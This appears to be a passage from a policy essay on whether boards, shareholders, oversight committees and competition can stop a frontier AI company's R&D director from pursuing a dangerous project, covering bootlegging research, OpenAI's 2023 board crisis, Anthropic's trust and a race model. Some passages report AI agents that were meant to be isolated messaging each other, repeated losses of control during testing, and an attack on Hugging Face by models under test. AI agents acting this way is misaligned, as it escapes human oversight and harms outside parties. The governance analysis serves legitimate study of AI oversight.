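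Neptune rewarded researchers who bootlegged, meaning those who did unofficial work. Each year a committee of managers gave its top rating to the researchers who had contributed most to new products and processes, and 24% of the sample had received it. For a researcher with one typical profile, spending 23% of their time on unofficial work instead of 14% was associated with a 17% higher probability of a top rating. Criscuolo and colleagues checked whether successful researchers were freer to bootleg, and found that earlier ratings did not predict later bootlegging. However, the benefit appeared only in units that were already innovative or where many colleagues also bootlegged.

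During the study, Neptune began selecting early ideas more strictly, and the average time spent on unofficial projects fell. Researchers who increased their unofficial work anyway became less likely to get the top rating. Criscuolo and colleagues studied only one company and point out that they had no control group, so the new rules may not have caused either change.

Researchers at Neptune often didn't ask for permission because they expected a refusal. A new idea has little evidence behind it, and managers who compare it with a mature project will usually pick the mature one. One product developer said that asking was a mistake "because they all say no". An engineer whose manager had rejected an idea said that getting some data "changes the whole power balance". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the engineer had become better informed (a higher e), while the manager's information (E) had not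 changed.

### Whom the work is for

Writers on bootlegging often describe it as work for the company's benefit. Criscuolo and colleagues make this part of their definition, so their results can't show how often bootlegging is done for the company's benefit. *The Presence of Bootlegging Activity in the R&D Department of High-Technology Firms* (Szwejczewski and Masoudnia, 2022) used interviews with known bootleggers to explore their reasons, but such interviews can't show how common each reason is among R&D staff in general.

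The Ford research is more useful here because de Jong and colleagues deliberately looked for projects that did not fit the definition. They found three kinds of motive. Some people wanted to improve the company's products or practices and were waiting for a good moment to present their idea. Others solved a problem in their own work. One trainee, for example, built an app that cut a test procedure from five hours to five minutes, and told nobody until a supervisor happened to see him using his phone. A third group loved exploring their field and kept going wherever it led.

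Most projects outside people's assigned work are harmless to the company, and many are helpful. Utrecht University reports that such projects at Ford did not come at the expense of assigned work and often benefited the company. But only the people who wanted to change the company deliberately shared their results. Projects done to solve a personal problem or satisfy curiosity could stay hidden permanently.

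Unapproved work, or bootlegging, also tends to stay close to what the company already does. Augsdörfer (2004), in *Path dependency in unplanned R&D*, found that the results of bootlegging followed the company's existing technical path, even though managers had not chosen the projects. Globocnik, Peña Häufler and Salomo (2022), in *Organizational Antecedents to Bootlegging*, discuss bootlegging as a possible way for companies to get new ideas from below, alongside those that management plans.

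These findings are reassuring for most companies. An unapproved project at a battery maker, for example, would probably produce another battery. But at a frontier AI company, the existing technical path leads towards more powerful AI systems, so even an ordinary, loyal director who wants to help the company may build one without approval.

### Two people who carried on

Surveys of scientists and engineers provide little information about people with a director's rank. Tetsuya Mizoguchi is a closer example. He was an executive in the Toshiba division that made large mainframe computers, and he was convinced that people would buy a light, portable personal computer. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Toshiba's management rejected the idea, but Mizoguchi went ahead without their approval and developed what the magazine calls the first laptop. It appeared in 1985 and made Toshiba a leader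 in the new market.

Mizoguchi's superiors used their formal authority to refuse the project, but it continued anyway. They were also wrong about the market, which is why business writers still tell the story. Those writers rarely praise executives who defied a refusal and produced a computer that no one wanted, so successes like this make defiance look wiser than it usually is. Mizoguchi could hardly have manufactured and sold laptops around the world without Toshiba, so his superiors got another chance to refuse, this time with a working product in front of them. A director who wanted an AI system only for internal use might never have to give superiors that second chance.

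Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving cars, kept taking test cars on routes that were off limits even after another executive, Isaac Taylor, found out in 2011. The two men argued, and Levandowski took Taylor for a drive to show him why he thought it was necessary. Charles Duhigg reported this in *The New Yorker* in October 2018, relying partly on unnamed sources.

Levandowski and Taylor were on a freeway when their car boxed in a Toyota Camry that was trying to merge. The Camry swerved and spun into the median. Levandowski, acting as the safety driver, turned hard to avoid it, and Taylor injured his spine so badly that he later needed several operations. According to Duhigg, Levandowski defended the incident afterwards as a valuable source of data. He kept his leadership role and continued to use unofficial routes.

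Toshiba's managers had turned down a product they expected to fail, whereas the Google case involved physical danger, some of it to a Camry driver who did not know that the car in the next lane was an experiment. Levandowski was also valuable to Google, and stopping him might have meant losing him or slowing the project. The simplest version of the model leaves this out, because it assumes that a superior who learns the truth can overrule the director without losing anything. Aghion and Tirole mention briefly that a company's wish to keep key people can affect who gets their way. They also consider a superior who would lose something by stopping a project that has begun, and who therefore steps in only when the expected loss from continuing is larger. Such a superior may never step in if that loss falls mainly on someone outside the company, such as the Camry driver.

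### Large training runs and small experiments

None of these studies covered a frontier AI company, where superiors should find hidden work easier to detect than at a carmaker. Work done in an engineer's spare hours leaves few traces, but a large training run takes machines away from other teams, so a director could not easily carry one out without several people noticing.

Superiors may know how much compute a training run is using and when it will finish, but they depend on the director to tell them what the finished system will be able to do. In Aghion and Tirole's model, E is the probability that the superior learns what a project is worth, and superiors can't learn that from seeing that a cluster of machines is busy. They know enough to ask questions, which Toshiba's management may not have, but they may not be able to judge the answers.

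Small experiments are much harder to pick out. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 did not go to the final training runs of released models, which suggests that small experiments have a lot of other work to blend into. The $200m project would have taken roughly 1% of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025. Neptune's scientists gave 14% of their time to unofficial projects, and the same share of OpenAI's spending would have been about $2.7bn. A director surely could not divert that much, because the spending includes salaries and computer logs are more accurate than people's records of their time.

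The director may not need to break any rules to get that far. The senior scientists at Neptune were bootlegging because the company had not given them the right to choose their own research. An R&D director often has that right, at least within a budget. If a junior employee ran an early experiment without approval, it would be unapproved research, but the same experiment may be an ordinary use of the director's authority, and no superior would expect to hear about it.

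Small experiments also affect the decision about a large run. By the time the director needs more compute than the research department has, the experiments may have shown that the idea works. The superior then first sees the project with promising results, much as Mizoguchi's superiors eventually saw a laptop. The superior may have a few weeks to decide, and perhaps a rival to worry about, after the director has had months to learn what the system might do.

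Some dangerous projects would not need a large training run. A director could take a model the company has already trained, train it further on a narrow task, and connect it to the company's other systems. This would cost a small fraction of what the original training did, and the result might look much like the Ford trainee's app, a tool someone built to speed up their own work. If it worked well, colleagues would want it too, and it could spread across the research department before anyone above the director asked what it could do.

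## What shareholders and boards can stop

The R&D director's immediate superiors may hear about a dangerous project late. Shareholders and board members will usually hear even later, because nearly everything they know about the research comes from the managers they oversee. They have strong formal powers. Shareholders can replace the board, the board can replace the chief executive, and the chief executive can dismiss the R&D director. But using these powers takes time, and while the project is going well, none of these people has a financial reason to start.

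### What a shareholder can do

Shareholders of most large American companies elect the board every year, normally from a list that the board has drawn up. An investor who dislikes the company's direction can nominate rival candidates. Engine No. 1, a small investment firm, did this at the oil company ExxonMobil in December 2020, although it held only about 0.02% of the shares. It complained of poor returns and a failure to plan for a shift away from oil. Some of the world's largest funds backed it, and by the following June its candidates had won three of the twelve seats.

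Owners can change a board, but Engine No. 1 took about half a year to do it, and it was attacking a strategy that anyone could read about, whereas investors cannot see an internal AI project. Even if someone leaked a nine-month project on its first day, it would be well advanced before the new directors joined the board.

A large fund that knew about the project might have a financial reason to oppose it. Take again the $200m project that is worth $250m to the company on average and costs everyone else $950m. A fund that owns 5% of every listed company would get 5% of the gain, but it would also own 5% of the other listed companies an accident would hurt. If those companies bore more than about 26% of the outside losses, the fund would lose money overall. But funds seldom vote on such reasoning. Engine No. 1, for example, won much of its support by arguing that Exxon was making too little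 money.

A shareholder can also put a proposal to the annual meeting, but most proposals are only requests, which the board can ignore even if they win a majority. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they used AI and what ethical guidelines they followed. The request won more than a third of the votes at Apple and more than 40% at Netflix, a lot for a proposal that management opposed. A proposal at Amazon the same year for a new board committee on AI and human rights got only about 10%. Investors seem more willing to ask for information than to change how the board is organized. None of these proposals would have stopped a project, and a company could report on its use of AI without mentioning a system that only its research department was running.

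Selling the shares is easier, but the money comes from other investors, so the sale doesn't reduce the research budget. If enough people sell, the price falls, which makes it harder for the company to raise new money and cuts the value of executives' stock. That is a weak threat to a company that already has the money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's cash at $131bn. A $200m project would use about 0.15% of it.

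Where share prices do influence managers, slow research is cut or delayed first. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending on items such as R&D, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that somewhat reduced the company's value. What they said they would do may differ from what they had done, but they had little reason to invent an answer that made them look bad. The survey fits Jeremy Stein's account of managers who give up later profits to protect this year's.

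Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) comes closer to showing cause and effect. Bernstein compared American companies that listed on the stock market with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. A company might withdraw because its research was going badly, so he relied on swings in the Nasdaq index just after the filing, which influence whether companies list but are unrelated to their research. Listing lowered the quality of a company's own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, by roughly 40%. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less original work. The listed companies partly compensated by hiring new inventors and buying inventions from other firms.

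An R&D director might therefore find it harder to pursue an adventurous idea at a listed company than at a private one. But an inventor who leaves can take the idea elsewhere, and neither study separated dangerous research from harmless research. The companies Bernstein studied were also far smaller than today's frontier AI companies, some of which have share structures that give the stock market little influence.

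### Founders who hold most of the votes

At Meta, outside shareholders can't win any vote that Mark Zuckerberg opposes. He owns less than 15% of the company but controls about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. In 2019 some investors proposed replacing him with an independent chairman. The proposal failed, although campaigners calculated that about two thirds of the votes outside his control had gone in favour.

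Anthropic plans a related arrangement for its listing. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. The seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, held by a company called Founder LLC (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Each founder who stays has one vote on how to use that share. The founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares between them, so their actual majority will be larger. Anthropic warns investors that this will make it harder to remove board members by a shareholder vote (UA.News, *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*).

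Founder control can help or hinder the R&D director. Founders who think a project is too dangerous can cancel it and let the share price fall, which a hired chief executive might not dare to do. But if they like the project, no ordinary shareholder can overrule them. A co-founder who also ran the company's research would be in an even stronger position, because they would hold one of the seven votes that control Founder LLC.

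### Lawsuits and the duty of oversight

A shareholder who cannot win a vote can still sue board members for neglecting their duties. The shareholder normally sues on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. After an accident in the running example, the suit could recover at most the company's own $5bn loss, and the people who suffered the other $95bn would have to bring their own cases.

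The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 Delaware decision, *Caremark*. According to a Mondaq legal briefing, board members can breach it by failing to set up any system for reporting serious risks to them, or by consciously ignoring the system they have. The judge in *Caremark* required a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, so carelessness alone is not enough, and called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

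Procedure also makes it harder for shareholders to hold directors liable. They usually have to persuade the court, with specific facts, that the board can't fairly decide whether to sue its own members. They have to do this before they can demand documents through the lawsuit, so they depend mostly on minutes and board papers that the law lets them inspect beforehand. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the range of papers they can ask for. The courts also distinguish between failing to watch for lawbreaking or deadly accidents and taking a business risk that turned out badly, and they rarely hold board members liable for the second.

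*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder sued, and a lower court dismissed the case, partly because the company had food safety manuals and government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report problems. Managers had received alarming test results that never appeared in the board's minutes. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, the court considered food safety too important for the board to leave entirely to managers.

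Boeing shareholders made a similar argument after two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge let their case proceed on both grounds. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee in charge of aircraft safety, received no regular reports on it, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The two sides settled for $237.5m, which Boeing's insurers paid. The Blue Bell case also ended in a settlement, so neither court decided whether the board members had breached their duty.

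A frontier AI company can easily create a safety committee, put safety on the board's agenda and tell managers to report on it, which Blue Bell and Boeing allegedly failed to do. The R&D director's project may still go ahead, because the duty requires the board to have a way of hearing about danger and to take what it hears seriously, but not to make the right decision. National Law Review's *The Board Director's Playbook* points out that Delaware law also protects board members who rely in good faith on reports from the company. The board's defence may therefore be a reassuring report from the R&D director, the person who most wants the project.

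The R&D director could face a claim too. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that a company's officers have a duty of oversight within their own areas. An R&D director senior enough to count as an officer might breach that duty by knowingly keeping a serious danger from the board. The claim would have to meet the same high standard for proving bad faith, so it would probably fail if the R&D director sincerely believed the system was safe.

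In October 2026 Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, claimed that a warning from an outside auditor would expose board members to personal liability. The claim matters because several AI companies had just promised in the White House Accord to use outside auditors and board committees. Kupor is right that a written warning would change the board's position, because its members could no longer argue that nobody had told them. If they ignored the warning, they would be doing roughly what Boeing's shareholders accused its board of doing.

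A board that wanted the project could fairly easily hold a meeting, ask the R&D director to reply, hire a second expert and record its reasons for continuing. If its members did this in good faith, they would probably not be liable even if the auditor turned out to be right. According to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, no final Delaware decision has yet applied *Caremark* to failures in governing AI, so there is little precedent. Cases that survive the early stages tend to settle, often with insurers' money.

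Kupor's claim is therefore true of board members who ignore the warning, but doubtful for those who consider it and carry on. The auditor would still have forced the board to discuss a project that the R&D director might have preferred to keep from it.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The quickest action a board can take against a manager it distrusts is dismissal. OpenAI's board tried this with its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. Its board was responsible for the nonprofit's mission and had no duty to make money for investors, so it was as free as any board to remove a valuable leader.

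Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. That autumn Sutskever sent other members roughly seventy pages of messages and documents, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of an April 2026 article in *The New Yorker*. The memos alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and the board, including facts about safety procedures.

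On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside members removed Altman. In public they said only that he had been "not consistently candid" with them (quoted in Caputo, 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*). They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13bn to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before it was announced.

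The board appointed the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive, and two days later replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, and the crisis had put the sale in doubt.

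Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said that Altman presented himself as a board member with no financial interest in the company but did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes on several occasions. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports her claim that Altman lied to other board members to try to push her off the board.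 She said that by the end, the four members who voted against him could not believe what he told them.

Altman replied that he disagreed strongly with her recollection of events. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected a great success, so Altman might honestly not have considered the launch a matter for the board. OpenAI said that he had held the Startup Fund only temporarily and had no financial interest in it. He gave up control of it in 2024. The journalist Kara Swisher thought that the board had no legitimate reason to question Altman's candour, but Marcus rejects that view in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*.

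The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its powers after a breakdown of trust, that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the old board had not removed him over concerns about product safety. Taylor cited this conclusion in his reply to Toner. But OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the people who commissioned it had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

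The argument continued in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. The jury watched recorded testimony from Toner and another former board member, who said they had raised concerns about safety processes (Courthouse News). Altman called himself an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Musk's lawyer said that people he had done business with called him a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*). Musk's case was that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so we cannot infer from the verdict whether Altman had misled the board in 2023.

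Toner's charge about safety processes is the most relevant to the R&D director. If she is right, the board of a frontier AI company was judging its safety arrangements on wrong information supplied by the person those arrangements were supposed to restrain. If Altman is right, four board members dismissed a chief executive over a misunderstanding. In either case, the board's power to dismiss him depended on the staff accepting the decision, and a rich company was ready to hire them all.

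An R&D director would probably be easier to remove than a chief executive. The chief executive can dismiss the director without a board vote, and few R&D directors could persuade nine tenths of a company to threaten to resign. A director whose team would follow them to a rival could still threaten to leave with them, and Google's treatment of Anthony Levandowski suggests that a smaller loss is sometimes enough to worry a company. A board might also do better than OpenAI's did by showing employees its evidence and choosing a permanent successor beforehand. Even after a dismissal, the project can continue until somebody withdraws its compute and restricts access to the model weights.

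### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI later changed who oversees its chief executive. In October 2025 it reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change because they supervise charities, and they agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

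Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only OpenAI's foundation can appoint members of the company's board, and it can also remove them. On safety and security issues, the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

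If the board followed this rule honestly, it would refuse the R&D director's $200m project, because the expected loss to humanity, including the company, is $700m. But the rule covers only safety and security issues, so somebody must first recognise the project as one. If it reached the board as one line in a research budget, the members could approve it for the profit.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys its models. It can demand safeguards and halt a release, even one that falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its members receive, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

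It is less clear that the committee could stop the R&D director from using an unreleased system inside the company, because halting a release would not prevent internal use. The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which sounds broad enough to cover internal deployment. But OpenAI has not published the contract that creates this right. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of the restructuring, points out that the company has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

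At Musk's trial, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed models on other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that a committee of outsiders can slow down a frontier AI company. But OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee intervened, so it's hard to know whether the committee could slow down a project the company's leaders badly wanted.

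The committee's record before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is unknown. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff noticed as early as May that agents meant to be isolated on separate tasks were exchanging messages. On 27 June the company's responders connected suspicious activity to the test that later led to the attack, and advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody has said publicly whether the committee was told about any of this. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, the committee either heard about a long series of failures and let the tests continue, or did not hear about many of them.

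Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. They depend on information from the company's staff. Caputo described how this worked in 2024. A Preparedness team tested models and reported to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to refer the matter to OpenAI's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed that group's members, who had no protection against removal. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team shortly before the July attack.

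Paul Christiano, an expert on keeping AI systems under human control who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. He needs less help understanding the research, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms he should raise E, the chance that the people above the R&D director can work out what a project is worth. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would lose control of AI irreversibly and very soon, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He also attends board meetings as an observer without a vote, as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

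Christiano and Kolter are the only two of the eleven board members of OpenAI's foundation who do not also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. To overrule the company's board, the other nine would have to act against a board they belong to. *Not For Private Gain* puts the foundation's holding in the company at close to $200bn. The foundation could spend that money on good causes, so even a conscientious member might hesitate to damage the company's value.

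OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The foundation's power over the company's board comes from a special class of stock, and public investors would not get that power unless the foundation gave it up. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to such a change. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this power and the committee's contract would remain in place after a listing.

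The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. Not For Private Gain recalled that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". California's lawsuit of November 2026 names both the company and the foundation as defendants, under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

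### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic also has a separate body above its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To stop a project, the trustees would have to find board members willing to order him to stop it and to replace him if he refused.

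The trust's only known actions so far are appointments to the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board early in October 2026, before the listing. Four of the seven seats were the trust's to fill, but one of those was vacant. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two of the others, and an investors' representative held the last. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so the trust's three appointees could all have voted against a project and lost if the other three had supported it.

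After the listing, the founders will also be able to use their 50.1% of the votes to elect the board members whom the trust does not choose. Because the trust elects the majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from needing an independent committee to nominate board members. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Once most of the founders have left, board members will serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third will come up for election each year.

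The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's industry has long tested dangerous products before it can sell them. But neither member is an AI researcher, so they would need someone other than the R&D director to tell them what a system could do.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could help the founders overrule the trust without making such a threat.

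## What competition between firms filters out and what it favours

Founders, trustees and shareholders may disagree about who should run a company, but they all have to worry about its rivals. Many people who expect a corporation to restrain its R&D director are relying on competition to make it do so. A company that lets a manager use its engineers and machines for a private obsession will fall behind one that doesn't, so it has to stop the manager or lose customers.

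Competition ends some personal research programmes. When rivals cut prices and improve their products, a company has little money left for research that helps with neither. It may also refuse to pay for an idea that rivals could use too. Bostrom explains in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that basic ideas are public goods, and that a company without some market power cannot capture the value of the ideas it originates. Companies still have reasons to do such research. Copying takes time, so the inventor gets a head start, and a company that does its own research is better at using other people's. The company may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company invents a way to reach ore in its own ground.

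The director's system would avoid most of this pressure if the company kept it for internal use. Rivals can't easily copy a system they have never seen, and a tool that speeds up research is worth most to a company that already has a large research department.

Competition can lead a company to reject a dangerous project or to approve it. In the running example, the company expected to gain $250m from a $200m project with a 10% chance of a $5bn prize. It would refuse the project if copying by rivals left it with less than half of the prize. With a $1bn prize, the company expected to lose $150m and refused even without copying. But if success would also stop a rival from taking $3bn of the company's existing profits, the 10% chance of success adds $300m to the project's expected value. The company then expects to gain $150m and approves the project. An accident is as likely as before, and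 society gains nothing when profits stay with one company instead of moving to another.

Competition mostly stops projects in companies with little money to spare, when the project would bring no lead over rivals or a lead they could copy at once. It favours a dangerous project when the first company to succeed takes most of the market, when skipping precautions saves time, and when other people would bear most of the damage. A company far ahead of its rivals is under less pressure to skip precautions or to drop projects that bring no lead. It has more time to test its systems carefully, but it can also keep funding dangerous research that its director pursues out of personal interest.

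### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competitors would give up to win. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

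The number µ measures how much capability matters relative to taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, the teams' capabilities are usually so far apart that the extra point makes little difference. If µ is 0.1, a team that takes no precautions will beat any team that takes full precautions, however capable that team is.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Companies can have high enmity in this sense without hating each other. Suppose success is worth $5bn to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a disaster costs each company $5bn, whoever causes it. Losing is then halfway between the other two outcomes, so e is 0.5. If the loser would also lose $5bn of existing business,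 e is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. This could happen in practice, because a company may know its staff and budget without knowing how hard the problem is.

Both teams choose the same s, so each has a one in two chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

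se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

Here s is 1/2, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety.)

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, the equilibrium is s = x/(en − e + 1), which is x/2 in this case. A weak team takes few precautions because it has little chance of winning otherwise, while a strong one can take more and still have a good chance. The stronger team still wins. Its capability is 2/3 on average, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of a disaster is 67%.

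If both teams know both capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap between those capabilities, Δ. The leader chooses a level of precaution s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were more careful than that, the team behind could overtake it by cutting precautions, and would gain more from winning than it lost from the added risk. With two teams, the gap is 1/3 on average, so the chance of a disaster is again 67%.

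The formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams, each has only a one in five chance of winning, so it will rarely suffer from skipping precautions, but skipping them improves its chances as much as before. If capabilities are public, more teams also mean a smaller gap between the top two. Extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With e = 1 and µ = 10, going from two teams to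 five lowers the chance of a disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when a risk is worth taking. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is just behind risks losing if it is careful. In the last row of the table, two teams without this knowledge take full precautions, since cutting them would probably not change who wins. If the teams can see each other's capabilities, they sometimes find that they are almost level, and then a small cut in precautions decides the race.

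In the model, the race would also be safer if a disaster cost each company more. If it cost $100bn instead of $5bn, while success was still worth $5bn to the winner and nothing to the loser, losing would seem mild by comparison and e would drop from 0.5 to about 0.05. For two teams with µ = 1 and public capabilities, the chance of a disaster would fall from 42% to about 5%.

### What the model leaves out

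Critics of this picture most often reject the assumption that safety only slows a company down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that commercial competition pushes companies towards less safety, but argues that a "Race to the Top" counteracts this. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the model's terms, safety would then raise a company's capability by attracting better staff, which could make up for some of the lost speed.

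Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but doubts that it outweighs the harm. Anthropic is a more influential example when it is ahead, but its efforts to get ahead make other companies race harder. He also suspects that some job candidates praise whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Even if Amodei is right, recruits and customers can only reward practices they know about, and they would not know whether an R&D director had skipped a test on an internal system.

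The model also makes the doubtful assumption that each team's capability is independent of the others'. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American AI systems to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If followers depend on the leader in this way, a leader that slows down loses less of its lead than the model implies.

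The teams in the race model also know exactly how much risk they are taking. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in the WBOI interview *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely and that companies are improvising. A company may therefore take a far greater risk than it intends. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and only after the race ends. But the AI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so a company can do damage long before it wins. A company can also change course after a warning, which the teams in the model never do.

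The history of Anthropic's first Claude model is hard to fit to a theory of competition as a race with a single winner. Amodei said in Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that the company held Claude back for about six months because of doubts about safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic lost the first round, as the theory would predict for a team that chose more safety. But the race continued, and by September 2026 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as the company winning it.

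### What companies promise to do about rivals

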